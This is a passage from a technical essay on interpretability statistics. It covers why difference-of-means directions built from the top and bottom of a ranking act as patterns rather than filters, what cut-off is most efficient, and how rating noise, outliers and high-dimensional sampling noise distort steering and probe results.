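Suppose that activations have two normally distributed coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the correlation between them is 0.8. Let the score be s = 2h₁ − h₂, so w = (2, −1). Then

Σw = (1 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1), 0.8 × 2 + 1 × (−1)) = (1.2, 0.6)

The contrast between the top and bottom fifths of the ranking is about (2.50, 1.25), which is 53 degrees away from w. Its second coordinate has the opposite sign from w's. Examples score highly mostly because h₁ is high, and a high h₁ usually comes with a high h₂, so the top fifth has the higher average h₂ even though raising h₂ alone lowers the score.

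The discrepancy can be much larger when the cloud is far wider in some directions than in others, because multiplying by Σ scales the component of w along each principal axis by the variance along that axis. Suppose w has a component of about 1 along an axis with variance 1, and a component of 0.1 along an axis with variance 100. In Σw those components become about 1 and 10, so the contrast points within 6 degrees of the wide axis, even though w lies mostly along the narrow one.

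Multiplying the contrast by Σ⁻¹ recovers w up to length, and full sliced inverse regression makes this correction. In language models this is often impossible to do directly, because a covariance matrix estimated from a few hundred examples in 4,096 dimensions has no inverse. Tan and colleagues' version of the method avoids the inversion but assumes that only a few of the original variables matter. That assumption is hard to justify in a residual stream, where no operation singles out individual coordinates.

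### Ranking by a unit's own activation

When researchers rank texts by the activation of a single unit, coordinate j of the activation vector, w has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, so Σw is column j of the covariance matrix. Each entry of the contrast is then proportional to the covariance between the corresponding coordinate and unit j.

In the two-coordinate cloud, ranking by h₁ alone gives a contrast of about (2.80, 2.24), which is 39 degrees from the unit's own axis even though h₂ is not part of the score. The vector shows which coordinates tend to be active when the unit is active. A unit that has no effect on anything would yield a vector just as large. If adding the vector changes the model's output, the change may come entirely from the other coordinates, so finding out what the unit does requires changing that unit alone.

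For a unit that reads from the residual stream, such as an MLP neuron, w is its input weight vector. The contrast in the residual stream again points along Σw, so it can differ a good deal from w, which determines when the unit responds.

### Patterns and filters

The difference between w and Σw also matters in the study of brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) compare two uses of these recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A surgeon needs to know which parts of the brain carry out a function to avoid cutting them, while someone building a brain-computer interface only needs to read the patient's intentions accurately.

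The interface needs a *filter*, a set of weights that extracts a signal from the data, while the surgeon needs the *pattern*, the strength of the signal in each channel of the recording. Suppose one channel records a brain signal plus a strong heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the brain signal perfectly, so the best filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because the brain signal appears only in the first channel. A surgeon who took the filter's weights as a map would wrongly conclude that the brain signal is present in both channels.

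In their next example, two groups have means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and within each group the coordinates have variances 1.02 and 0.15 and covariance −0.30. The second coordinate on its own contains no information about the group, but the best linear classifier uses the weights (1, 2) because they cancel much of the noise that the coordinates share. The classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the group label, compared with 0.83 for the first coordinate alone. A threshold halfway between the groups would misclassify about 1% of examples along the filter (the classifier's weights) and 7% along the pattern (the first coordinate).

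For a single signal, Haufe and colleagues prove that the pattern is proportional to Σ times the filter, which is the same relation as in sliced inverse regression. A contrast direction is therefore a pattern. To turn it into a filter, multiply by an inverse covariance matrix, which gives *linear discriminant analysis*. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* writes this for a model's activations as

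w_LDA ∝ Σ_W⁻¹ (μ⁺ − μ⁻)

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the centroids and Σ_W is the covariance within the groups, pooled over both. The result has the same direction as the plain difference if the groups vary equally in every direction, with no correlations. It also does so if the difference happens to lie along one of the principal axes of the within-group cloud.

The plain difference often does well on new data, although in theory a researcher who only wants to read a property should prefer the filter. Another EleutherAI post reports that reading concepts from the plain difference is particularly robust when the data change, but leaves the explanation to future work. This is probably partly because a filter relies on the correlations in the noise staying the same. If the covariance in Haufe and colleagues' second example changes from −0.30 to 0.30, the classifier with weights (1, 2) misclassifies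 19% of examples, while the error along the plain difference stays at 7%.

Filters are also harder to estimate. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) simulates points in two dimensions, with a signal along the horizontal axis and noise at various angles. The pattern stayed on the axis, while the fitted classifier's weights turned away from it, which reduced the noise's effect. With little data, the classifier's direction also depended on the random seed and on the strength of the penalty on large weights.

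*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives a direct argument for using the pattern in interventions. If activations move along a vector v, the pattern, when a concept changes, then a linear readout with weights r changes in proportion to r·v. The readout is therefore unaffected by the concept only if r is perpendicular to v. Making r perpendicular to the filter leaves r·v free to take any value. Similarly, projecting out the filter to remove a concept disables one detector, but in general another linear detector can still find the concept.

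Fel and colleagues tested this on an image model trained to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In the training photos, every waterbird was on a water background and every landbird on land, so the model could predict the labels from the background alone. They estimated a background direction by pasting 64 birds onto both kinds of background and taking the difference of means, then penalised the model's output for depending on that direction. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 51.6% to between 93 and 97.7%, depending on the form of the penalty. The results improved steadily as they moved the direction from the filter towards the pattern.

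Sparse autoencoders contain both kinds of direction. The encoder weights are a filter, because they compute a feature's activation from the residual stream. The decoder vector is a pattern, because it is what the feature contributes when the autoencoder rebuilds the residual stream. The two coincide only if the dictionary's vectors are all at right angles. Fel and colleagues add that encoder weights tend to point away from features that often occur with their own, while decoder vectors do not. If a researcher ranks texts by a feature's activation, the contrast should therefore resemble the decoder vector more than the encoder weights. The contrast will also include part of every other feature that tends to be active on the same texts, so comparing it with the decoder vector is an easy way to see what else it contains.

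### A worst-case argument for steering

In the same 2023 EleutherAI post, Belrose gave a different reason to steer with the plain difference. Researchers' labels may not match the concept the network uses. Researchers might make mistakes when labeling statements true or false, or the network might represent something correlated with truth, such as what most people believe. Steering should still push the network's own concept the right way.

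Suppose that the network reads its concept with a linear function η(h) = β·h + α, whose weights β nobody knows. Belrose assumes only that η predicts the researchers' labels better than any constant guess does. Call such a readout *admissible*. Every admissible readout then satisfies β·d > 0, where d is the difference of means. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose β·d ≤ 0. The average of η over the positive examples is then no higher than its average over the negative ones.
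2. Replace each prediction with the average for its group. If the loss function is convex, this can't increase the expected loss.
3. Replace both group averages with the overall average. This raises the prediction for the positives or leaves it alone, and does the reverse for the negatives, so again the loss can't increase.
4. The result is a constant guess that does at least as well as η, which contradicts the assumption.

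Adding a vector u to the activations changes η by β·u. If u points along d, the change is positive for every admissible readout. If u points in any other direction, some β has a positive product with d and a negative one with u. The converse theorem in the post shows that any β with β·d > 0 becomes admissible after suitable rescaling and shifting, so adding u can lower η for an admissible readout. In Haufe and colleagues' example, the difference of means points along (1, 0) and the best classifier along (1, 2). If the network's readout has the weights (1, −1), steering along the difference of means raises η and steering along the classifier's weights lowers it.

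The guarantee is quite weak because it covers only the sign of the effect. β·d can be positive but arbitrarily close to zero, in which case steering does almost nothing at any reasonable strength. The worst case also includes readouts that no trained network is likely to have. A researcher who knew β would do better to steer along β, which gives the largest change in η for a vector of a given length.

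The assumptions are fairly strong for a real network. There must be a linear readout that later layers use, and the edit must consist of adding a vector. The loss must be convex and fall as predictions move towards the correct label, though the usual classification losses meet both conditions. The theorem also uses the true means rather than estimates from a sample.

The theorem covers every linear readout that predicts the labels better than a constant does, including readouts of unintended properties. If a readout of text length helps to predict which texts are formal, steering along the formality contrast must also raise the length readout. Belrose's argument therefore implies that steering will not miss the network's concept, but also that it will move everything correlated with that concept.

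### Four assumptions

To treat a contrast direction as the direction of a property, a researcher has to assume the following.

1. The score measures the property. Random errors that are unrelated to the activations only shorten the contrast, as mislabelled examples do. Systematic errors turn it. Raters who mistake long texts for formal ones add length to the direction however many texts they rate.
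2. The mean activation changes linearly with the score. If it follows a curve instead, the contrast joins two points on the curve and ignores the route between them, as with the neutral sentences in Lyngbaek and colleagues' sentiment data. Its direction then depends on the cut-off.
3. One dimension is enough. Cook notes that sliced inverse regression needs at least one more slice than the number of directions it has to find. Two groups can therefore give one direction at most, and a property that needs several will lose the others.
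4. No other feature moves with the score. Fel and colleagues' derivation requires the concept to vary independently of everything else in the data used to estimate it, and they came close to this by showing the same birds on both backgrounds. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) observes that researchers usually fit each concept's direction separately, so concepts that occur together in the data can end up with similar directions. This applies to patterns as well as to classifier weights.

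Sliced inverse regression also needs the *coverage condition*, which is the assumption that the slice averages miss none of the directions that matter. The linearity condition keeps the averages within the span of those directions, but they may still miss some of them. Cook points out that the coverage condition can fail even when the data are normally distributed.

### When opposite changes cancel

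Scrucca gives a simple case. Take four independent variables X₁ to X₄, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the score be

Y = X₁ + X₂²

The score depends more on X₂ than on X₁. The variance of X₂² is 2 and that of X₁ is 1, so two thirds of the variation in the score comes from X₂. An example with X₂ = 2 has the same score as an otherwise identical example with X₂ = −2, so the two always fall in the same group. Because they are equally common, they cancel in the group's mean. The mean of X₂ is therefore zero at every score, and the contrast points along X₁ alone. More data or a different cut-off won't change this.

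The covariance identity still holds here because the covariance between X₂ and Y is zero, but zero covariance does not mean that X₂ is unrelated to the score. Something similar could easily happen with texts. Suppose raters score film reviews for how opinionated they are. Raves and savage reviews both go in the upper group, and if they are equally common and equally far from neutral, their sentiment cancels. The contrast keeps whatever the two kinds of review have in common but does not show that the network represents sentiment.

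When the score depends only on X₂, the method fails completely. Scrucca simulated a score that was the square of a weighted sum plus a little noise, with 200 examples and five variables. Sliced inverse regression returned a direction 88 degrees from the true one.

The missing information is in each group's spread. In the first example, high scorers tend to have X₂ values far from zero on either side, while low scorers have values close to zero. A second-order method therefore compares the groups' variances as well as their means. Scrucca instead fits several clusters within each slice and uses their centres, so the two sides no longer cancel. This reduced the angle from 88 degrees to 5.

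Fel and colleagues produced equal means in a real network. At an intermediate layer of their bird model, they applied a method that makes the mean activation the same for both backgrounds, while the rest of the training continued. A newly fitted linear probe for the background had an AUROC of 0.59 at that layer, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98 because information about the background remained in how the coordinates varied together. Two layers later, linear probes could detect the background again.

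### Tail inverse regression

A score can also depend on different things in different parts of its range. *Tail Inverse Regression* (Aghbalou, Portier and colleagues, 2021) adapts sliced inverse regression to predicting very high values, such as extreme losses in a financial crash. It looks for the directions that are enough to predict whether the score exceeds a threshold, as that threshold rises towards the top of the range. This may take fewer directions than the ordinary method needs for the score as a whole.

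Their main example is a mixture of two processes, each producing half of the scores. In the first, a set of variables, V, drives the score, which exceeds y with probability e^(−y). In the second, other variables, W, drive the score, which exceeds y with probability 1/y² for y above 1. About 35% of scores above 2 come from the first process, but fewer than 1 in 200 of those above 10 do. Averaging activations over the very highest scores will therefore reveal W and almost no trace of V, although V drives half of the data.

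Aghbalou and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Once the variables are rescaled to remove their correlations, their average over examples above a score threshold approaches the directions that matter for extreme scores as the threshold rises. The proof needs a linearity condition and a limit on how much rare, very large values can contribute to the average. It also excludes scores that pile up at their maximum, so it doesn't cover a rating scale on which many texts get full marks. It is better suited to a unit whose activation has no upper limit.

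The theorem covers one end of the ranking, but a contrast direction uses both. Applying the theorem to −s covers the lowest scores, but the variables behind them may differ from those behind the highest. For example, texts might score extremely high on formality because of legal vocabulary and extremely low because of spelling mistakes. The contrast direction would then point towards legal vocabulary and away from spelling mistakes, and it might measure little of the formality of a correctly spelled recipe.

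## What is gained and lost by keeping only the extremes

Lowering the cut-off q widens the gap between the upper and lower groups, but it leaves fewer examples in each, so the centroids become noisier. For a normally distributed score, the best compromise is to keep about 27% at each end. A regression that uses every example does better still.

### The best cut-off for a normal score

Suppose that n examples have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the mean activation is linear in the score. Let z be the cut point with a fraction q of the scores above it, and let φ(z) be the height of the normal density there. The mean score above z is φ(z)/q. The mean below −z is the same number with a minus sign, so the gap between the group means is

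2φ(z)/q

Now take one coordinate of the activation vector. It rises by b for each unit of score, and it also varies with standard deviation σ for reasons unrelated to the score. The contrast in this coordinate averages b × 2φ(z)/q. Each centroid is a mean over nq examples, so the noise in their difference has standard deviation σ√(2/(nq)). The ratio of signal to noise is

(b√n / σ) × √2 φ(z)/√q

The first factor is the signal-to-noise ratio of a regression slope fitted to all n examples. The square of the second factor, 2φ(z)²/q, is the *efficiency* of the contrast. An efficiency of 81% means that a contrast built from a dataset of 1,000 examples is as precise as a regression on 810 examples. The second factor is the same for every coordinate, so the same cut-off is best for the whole vector.

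| Fraction kept at each end, q | Gap between group means, in standard deviations | Efficiency relative to regression on all examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.60 | 64% |
| 0.27 | 2.45 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 3.51 | 62% |
| 0.05 | 4.13 | 43% |
| 0.01 | 5.33 | 14% |

Setting the derivative of the efficiency to zero gives φ(z)/q = 2z, so the best cut-off is the score that equals half the upper group's average. For a normal score, this happens at z = 0.61, where the group's average is 1.22 and q is 0.27. Efficiency changes little around this peak. Keeping 20% at each end gives an efficiency of 78%, and keeping a third gives 79%. Prokopiou and colleagues' fifths and Hinjos and Urcelay's quarters were therefore both close to the best cut-off for a normal score, but keeping only the top and bottom 1% is far from it.

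Gelman and Park (2008), in *Splitting a Predictor at the Upper Quarter or Third*, show that the best cut is also half the average score above it for other symmetric distributions. If scores are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the best cut is at 1/3, the average above it is 2/3, and each group contains a third of the examples. The Laplace distribution has longer tails than the normal. With its scale set to 1, the average above any positive cut is 1 more than the cut, so the best cut is at 1 and each group contains only 18% of the examples. The efficiencies at these cuts are 89% for the uniform and 74% for the Laplace. A researcher who ranks texts by a unit whose activations have long tails therefore has some reason to choose a smaller q.

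### Where the 27 per cent rule came from

Psychologists compared extreme groups long before researchers did so with model activations. In 1900, Alfred Binet gave a battery of mental tests to the five most intelligent and six least intelligent children in a class of 32. *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach* (Preacher, Rucker and colleagues, 2005) traces the 27% cutoff for each extreme group to Truman Kelley, who derived it in a footnote to a 1928 monograph on telling teachers, research workers and administrators apart.

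Kelley returned to the rule in 1939 to check exam questions. Strong candidates answer a good question correctly more often than weak ones do, so the examiner ranks the candidates by total score and compares the top and bottom 27%. This saved a lot of arithmetic when people computed correlations by hand. That year John Flanagan published a chart, based on the rule, for estimating the correlation from the two groups' results.

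Cureton (1957), in *The upper and lower twenty-seven per cent rule*, gave a simpler derivation of the rule and obtained 33% for uniformly distributed scores. He also questioned the rule's assumptions that scores are normally distributed and that measurement errors are equally large in the high and low groups. Feldt (1961), in *The use of extreme groups to test for the presence of a relationship*, found that a t-test, the standard test for a difference between two means, is most likely to detect a relationship when it compares the top and bottom 25 to 27%. This held over a wide range of correlations. Feldt (1963), in *Note on use of extreme criterion groups in item discrimination analysis*, showed that 27% is optimal only when the correlation is close to zero. At a correlation of 0.4, the best groups for estimating the correlation contain 20% each, but 27% works nearly as well, so he recommended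 no change. Fowler (1992), in *Using the extreme groups strategy when measures are not normally distributed*, simulated scores with various distributions and found about the same optimum for all of them except the uniform.

In a letter that Gelman (2015) published on his blog, the psychologist Gary McClelland objected that Gelman and Park had overstated the efficiency of extreme groups. Examples within a group still differ in score, and these differences add more to the spread of the outcome when score and outcome are more strongly correlated, so efficiency falls as the correlation rises. This matters little for the direction of a contrast vector because, when the mean activation is linear in the score, differences in score within a group affect only the vector's length.

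### Examples to run and activations already stored

The efficiencies in the table assume that the researcher already has activations for all n examples. But extreme groups were designed for the two-stage procedure Fowler describes, in which the score is easy to obtain for everyone but the other measurement takes so many resources that it can be made for only some people.

Suppose a researcher can run a network on only a fixed number of texts but can choose them from a much larger scored collection. The noise is the same at every cut-off, while the gap grows as q falls. Each text provides (φ(z)/q)² times as much information as a randomly chosen text in a regression, which is 1.5 times at a cut-off of 27%, 3.1 times at 10% and 7.1 times at 1%. A sample of 200 texts from the top and bottom 10% of a collection of 1,000 is as informative as a regression on about 616 random texts. The same number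 from the top and bottom 1% of a collection of 10,000 is as informative as a regression on about 1,420.

Genetics researchers face a similar trade-off, because they can measure a trait in many people but sequence the DNA of only a few. *Digging into the extremes*, a study of rare gene variants, doubled the size of its pool and compared the top and bottom 10%. It found that for all but one gene, this detected an association about as well as linear regression or better. The normal formula predicts a similar result, since doubling the pool raises its figure from 62% to about 123%.

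In interpretability, keeping only the extremes saves work when examples are much easier to score than to run through the network. The pitch of a tune or the charge of a protein takes very little compute, so if the network is very large, or has to write a long answer to each prompt, it makes sense to run only the extremes. The saving is usually small with human ratings, because every text has to be rated to find the extremes, and paying people to rate 1,000 texts costs far more than running a model on them. When the score is internal to the network, dropping the middle saves no runs, because the run that produces the score also produces the activations.

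In those last two cases the researcher can have every activation vector but discards the middle anyway. Preacher and colleagues call this *post hoc subgrouping* and strongly recommend against it. *Extreme Groups Designs* (Preacher, 2015) says it has the disadvantages of extreme groups and none of their advantages. With 1,000 rated texts and a 10% cut-off, the contrast is only as precise as a regression on 616 of them, so more than a third of the raters' work is wasted.

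### Directions from graded scores

The regression alternative is no harder to compute than the contrast. Up to its length, it is

Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄) h(xᵢ)

where sᵢ is the score of example xᵢ and s̄ is the mean score. Each activation vector counts in proportion to how far its score lies from the mean. A contrast instead gives every vector within a group the same weight. By the covariance identity, both methods estimate the same direction when the mean activation is linear in the score.

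Regression already allows for the ambiguity of middling examples, which is a common reason for dropping them, and nobody has to decide whether a text rated 5 out of 10 is formal or casual. Gelman and Park recall that a regression slope is an average of the slopes between all pairs of examples, weighted by the squared difference in score. A pair of texts rated 2 and 6 therefore counts 16 times as much as a pair rated 4 and 5.

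A researcher who can run only the extremes can still use the graded scores inside each group. The scores in the two tails together have variance 1 + zφ(z)/q, and fitting a line to them has an efficiency of 2q times that variance. At a cut-off of 27% this is 95%, compared with 81% for the plain difference of means. At 10% the efficiency rises only from 62% to 65%, because scores within such narrow groups differ little compared with the gap between the groups. Preacher and colleagues suggest that keeping the graded scores may be the most important improvement that users of extreme groups could make.

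Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, learned a direction from graded labels in a different way. They gave two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, Amazon appliance reviews and asked for a rating out of 5. At each layer, they fitted a nonlinear regression to predict the customer's rating from the last token's activations. For each review, they computed the gradient g of the prediction, the direction in activation space that raises the predicted rating fastest, and then averaged the matrices ggᵀ over all reviews. They used this average to adjust the regression so that influential directions counted for more, and repeated the cycle several times. The steering direction was the main axis of the final matrix.

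They then asked the models to review "average" versions of 100 items. Varying the steering strength moved the average rating through the whole range, including moderately good and moderately bad reviews. Beaglehole and colleagues present learning from graded ratings as an advantage over difference-in-means, but the weighted sum above also accepts graded ratings and needs no iteration. The two methods can give different directions. If the fitted predictor were linear, w·h plus a constant, then g would equal w for every review and their method would return w, which is a filter, while the weighted sum gives a pattern. The rating experiment used only their method, so it doesn't show how much the two-, three- and four-star reviews contributed.

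### Separation looks better between extremes

Extreme groups also make a probe look better than it is. Suppose a projection correlates 0.5 with the score, and both are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. Three quarters of the projection's variance is then unrelated to the score. The mean scores of the top and bottom 10% are 3.51 apart, so their mean projections are half that, about 1.75, apart. If one text is drawn at random from each group, the difference between their projections has a standard deviation of about 1.26. The text from the top group therefore has the higher projection 92% of the time, which is an AUROC of 0.92. If the groups are the top and bottom halves of the ranking instead, the same projection has an AUROC of 0.73.

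| Groups compared | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Top and bottom halves | 0.73 |
| Top and bottom 27% | 0.83 |
| Top and bottom 10% | 0.92 |
| Top and bottom 1% | 0.98 |

The projection correctly orders two texts drawn at random from the whole collection only two times in three. Within the middle 80% of the ranking, its correlation with the score is 0.36. A probe with a reported AUROC of 0.92 may therefore be of little use for most of the texts it is used on. AUROCs and values of the separation index d′ also can't be compared across papers that use different cut-offs. For example, d′ rises from 0.87 for the halves to 1.97 for the 10% tails.

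Correlations computed on the extremes are also too high. In this example, the correlation is 0.5 in the full sample but 0.72 across the two 10% tails. Karl Pearson published a correction in 1903 that recovers the original 0.5 from the score's variances in the full sample and in the tails, but Preacher and colleagues had not seen any recent extreme-groups study use it. Dropping the middle does not change the regression slope on average.

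This inflation occurs only when there is a real relationship. *How to Enhance the Power to Detect Brain–Behavior Correlations With Limited Resources*, which defends the use of extreme groups in brain imaging, points out that the average estimate remains zero when the true correlation is zero. A high AUROC between the tails of a new dataset is therefore decent evidence that the projection and the score are related. To find out how closely they are related, a researcher has to project a random sample of texts from the whole range.

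### What the missing middle can hide

Comparing only the extremes assumes that the relationship found there continues through the middle. Feldt thought the method suitable only when there was strong reason to assume the relationship was linear. Nothing computed from the two end groups could have revealed the bulge in Lyngbaek and colleagues' sentiment data.

Curvature can also make the direction depend on the cut-off. Suppose one coordinate rises steadily with the score, while a second stays at zero until the score is one standard deviation above the mean and then rises at the same rate. The second coordinate might respond to legal vocabulary, which appears only in very formal texts. Contrasting the top and bottom halves of the ranking gives a direction about 6 degrees from the first coordinate's axis. The angle grows to 12 degrees with the top and bottom 10%, and to 17 degrees with the top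 and bottom 1%. None of these directions is wrong, but the first compares more formal texts with less formal ones, while the last compares only the most and least formal texts.

Anyone who has the full set of activations can test whether a single direction describes the ranking well by cutting the ranking into ten slices and computing the centroid of each. If the centroids lie roughly along a line in order of score, it does. Computing the contrast at several cut-offs is a quicker check, but it can miss a bulge that is symmetrical about the middle of the ranking.

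Sometimes the tails contain most of the information. In *Digging into the extremes*, widening the groups beyond 10% reduced the chance of detecting an association, whereas the normal formula predicts a rise. For one gene, people above the 90th percentile of the trait were the most likely to carry a rare variant, and those below the 10th percentile almost never did. Adding people closer to the middle enlarged the groups but provided little information about the gene.

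*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) proposes that transformers concentrate reliable signals of a concept in the tail of its activation scores, which are the projections of individual tokens onto a concept vector. The finding concerns which tokens to trust when reading a property from a text, so it doesn't imply that the most highly rated texts give the best direction. The paper takes negative examples only from inputs that lack the concept altogether, because attention can carry information about a concept to other tokens in the same input. This practice is useful for internal scores in general.

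Selecting on two correlated scores at once causes a further problem. Suppose a researcher wants directions for both pitch and duration, cuts each score into thirds, and keeps only the four corners, such as high pitch with long notes. McClelland considered a case where two scores correlate at 0.5. The correlation rises to 0.7 among the corner examples. When he simulated an outcome that depended only on the first score, with a true coefficient of 1, a comparison of the corners gave coefficients of 0.96 for the first score and 0.11 for the second. The second effect is spurious. It appears because examples that are high on both scores tend to be higher on the first than examples that are high on the first alone, but the comparison treats all examples in a third as having the same score. Regressing the outcome on both original scores avoids the problem.

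### Noisy ratings at the extremes

Texts reach the top of a ranking partly because they have a lot of the property and partly because the rater happened to overrate them. If the rater scores them again, their ratings will on average be closer to the middle, which statisticians call *regression to the mean*. Preacher and colleagues simulated 1,000 people measured twice, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two measurements. About 24% of those in the top or bottom quarter the first time were in the middle half the second time. At a correlation of 0.80, it was 31%. No one moved from one extreme quarter to the other at 0.90, and only one person did at 0.80, so using extreme groups keeps outright mislabelling rare.

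However, choosing more extreme groups does not necessarily reduce the share of the gap between them that comes from rating error. Suppose a rating is the true property plus an independent error, both normally distributed, and let r be the correlation between two ratings of the same text. Then a fraction r of the gap is a difference in the true property and 1 − r is rating error, whatever the cut-off. With r = 0.8, the error share is a fifth. The top half of the ratings averages 0.80 standard deviations above the mean, of which 0.16 is error, and the top 1% averages 2.67, of which 0.53 is error.

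A smaller q therefore won't remove a systematic bias, such as a tendency to overrate long texts. Asking a second rater to score the selected texts shows how far the groups' scores regress toward the mean, but it can't detect a bias that both raters share.

Scores in the middle may not be the least reliable, either. Preacher and colleagues calculated the reliability of a typical 15-item questionnaire, meaning the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. It was 0.42 within the middle half of the population and 0.35 within each outer quarter, because the questions were of medium difficulty and distinguished best among people in the middle. Combining the two outer quarters raised it to 0.88, but only because the real differences between those two groups are so large.

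### Outliers and tails of a different kind

An example at distance D from the rest of its group moves the group's centroid by about D/(nq), where nq is the number of examples in the group. With 1,000 examples in total, that is D/270 at a cut-off of 27% and D/10 at 1%. Moving the cut-off from 27% to 1% therefore makes the outlier's influence 27 times as great, but only a little more than doubles the gap between the groups' scores.

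The location of outliers matters as much as their number. Anderson and colleagues note that bad examples showing the opposite of the intended behaviour have almost no effect on steering if the researcher can tune its strength afterwards. Outliers at the end of a ranking are rarely as harmless, because they often resemble each other in whatever made them rank there.

Suppose a researcher ranks a chat model's answers by length to find a direction for verbosity, and 2% of the answers are one-line refusals, shorter than all the others. With a cut-off of 25%, refusals make up 8% of the lower group. At 5% they make up 40%, and at 2% they are the whole group, so the vector points from refusing to answering at length. The longest answers may be equally unusual, because a model stuck repeating a sentence will often continue until it reaches the length limit. The same problem can occur on a larger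 scale when the two tails draw unequally on different sources.

Reading a few dozen examples from each end is probably a better precaution than relying on an automatic filter. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, tested a typical filter for broken text, which flags very short outputs, a word repeated at least six times in a row, and long runs of one character. In some conditions it flagged nothing, even though the outputs had only about a third of the usual variety of words. The model repeated whole phrases, so no word appeared six times in a row.

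### Labels drawn from the strongest examples

People who interpret the features of sparse autoencoders often read only the few texts at the top of the ranking, where a feature is most active. They label the feature with what those texts have in common, then check the label by steering with the feature's decoder vector at one typical strength. The label describes when the feature is most active, which may not be what the feature does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes this objection to top-activating examples generally, and adds that a biased dataset can make them misleading even when every text is real.

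*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested written explanations of individual neurons by intervening on them, and reports little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal effects the explanations implied. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found that a neuron's highest range of activations accounts for a very small percentage of its causal effect, and that weaker activations often come from very different inputs. They propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts instead of naming only the concept that matches its highest activations.

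Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen looked for the same problem in sparse-autoencoder features by steering at a range of strengths. One feature of the small chat model Qwen3-1.7B was most active on answers that often began by denying having thoughts or emotions, so they labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". If the label names what the feature does, adding its decoder vector should produce more disclaimers and subtracting it should produce fewer. They asked eight questions about the model's identity and collected 96 answers at each strength. (The activations at that layer have a typical length of about 1,577.)

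| Steering strength | Answers with a disclaimer | Variety of words, relative to unsteered answers |
|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% | 0.58 |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0.94 |
| 0 | 87.5% | 1 |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0.46 |
| +1000 | 0% | 0.16 |

Adding the vector reduced disclaimers instead of increasing them, so the label fails for this feature. At +500 the model wrote in a contemplative voice, and in one answer it described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". But only 12 of the 96 answers avoided repeating phrases and kept a normal range of words, compared with 89 of the unsteered answers.

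A similarly labelled feature in Gemma-2-2B gave cleaner text. Subtracting its vector at a strength of 200 left the variety of words almost unchanged. The share of answers written mainly as "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%, while the share with disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe this as the "we" voice replacing the disclaimer, but most answers had both. The drop in disclaimers could be predicted from the feature's label, but the change of pronoun could not.

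Other features responded more simply. One they labelled as being about humans creating art raised the share of outputs with philosophical vocabulary from 0% at −1000 to 50% without steering and 98.6% at +500. They also used 12,000 outputs to screen the 50 Qwen features that best distinguished philosophical answers to introspective questions from other text. The screen flagged one more switch, which turned out to be a string of words separated by commas. The screen doesn't show that switches are rare, because at strengths large enough to change Qwen's style, the text was usually already breaking down. They don't estimate how often labels fail this way.

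Some of the mismatch may come from the labels, which were based on texts from the experiment itself instead of a broad collection. Two new labellers, both instances of a Claude model, read the four texts on which the Qwen feature was most active, without being told where the texts came from. Neither mentioned disclaimers, and both described the texts as introspective reflection.

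## Sampling noise in thousands of dimensions

A contrast direction always separates the two groups it was built from. With thousands of dimensions and a few dozen examples in each group, the separation looks almost perfect even when the labels are random.

### Shuffled labels

Suppose that a researcher shuffles the formality scores of a collection of texts, so that the scores have nothing to do with the activations, and then builds a contrast direction as usual. The upper group has n₊ texts and the lower group n₋. In a coordinate with variance σ², chance alone gives the difference between the centroids a variance of σ²(1/n₊ + 1/n₋). Summing over all coordinates gives the expected squared length of the contrast:

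E‖d‖² = tr(Σ)(1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

Here tr(Σ), the *trace* of the covariance matrix Σ, is the sum of the coordinates' variances, so every extra dimension adds a little to the length. *Significance Analysis of High-Dimensional, Low-Sample Size Partially Labeled Data* (2015) notes that the measured distance between two groups is mainly accumulated error when dimensions far outnumber examples.

With 4,096 independent coordinates, each with variance 1, and 50 texts in each group, the expected squared length of the contrast is 4,096 × 0.04 = 163.84, so its length is about 12.8. This is also the gap between the groups' mean projections onto the contrast direction. Within each group, the projections have a standard deviation of about 1, so the groups are about 12.8 standard deviations apart and the AUROC on these 100 texts is 1.0.

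The gap appears because the direction was built from the same texts that are projected onto it. Each text makes up one fiftieth of its group's centroid, and its dot product with itself is about 4,096. Its own share therefore shifts its dot product with the contrast by about 82, or 6.4 after division by the contrast's length. The shift is upwards for texts in the upper group and downwards for those in the lower group. New texts get no such shift, so the direction can't separate them.

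In *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2013) drew two samples of 50 from the same 1,000-dimensional normal distribution. Along the direction of a trained classifier, the samples looked well separated. When they shuffled the labels and retrained the classifier, the new groups looked just as well separated.

Sampling noise can almost hide a real property. If the groups in the 4,096-dimensional example truly differed by 2 standard deviations along some direction, the expected gap would rise only from 12.8 to about 13.0. The gap produced by noise also inflates the separation index d′ in *Sweep Less, Steer More*.

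### Effective dimension

Real activations don't vary equally in every direction. The *effective dimension* measures how many directions share the variation:

D_eff = tr(Σ)² / tr(Σ²)

D_eff is 100 if the activations vary equally along 100 axes and not at all along the others, and close to 1 if one axis has nearly all the variance. With shuffled labels and n examples in each group, the gap between the groups is about √(2D_eff/n) standard deviations. This gap shrinks as D_eff falls because the chance difference between the group means tends to lie along the axes with the most variance, where the examples within each group are also widely spread.

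For a collection of 1,000 texts, the spurious gap depends on the cut-off as follows.

| Cut-off q | Texts per group | Gap if D_eff = 4,096 | Gap if D_eff = 100 |
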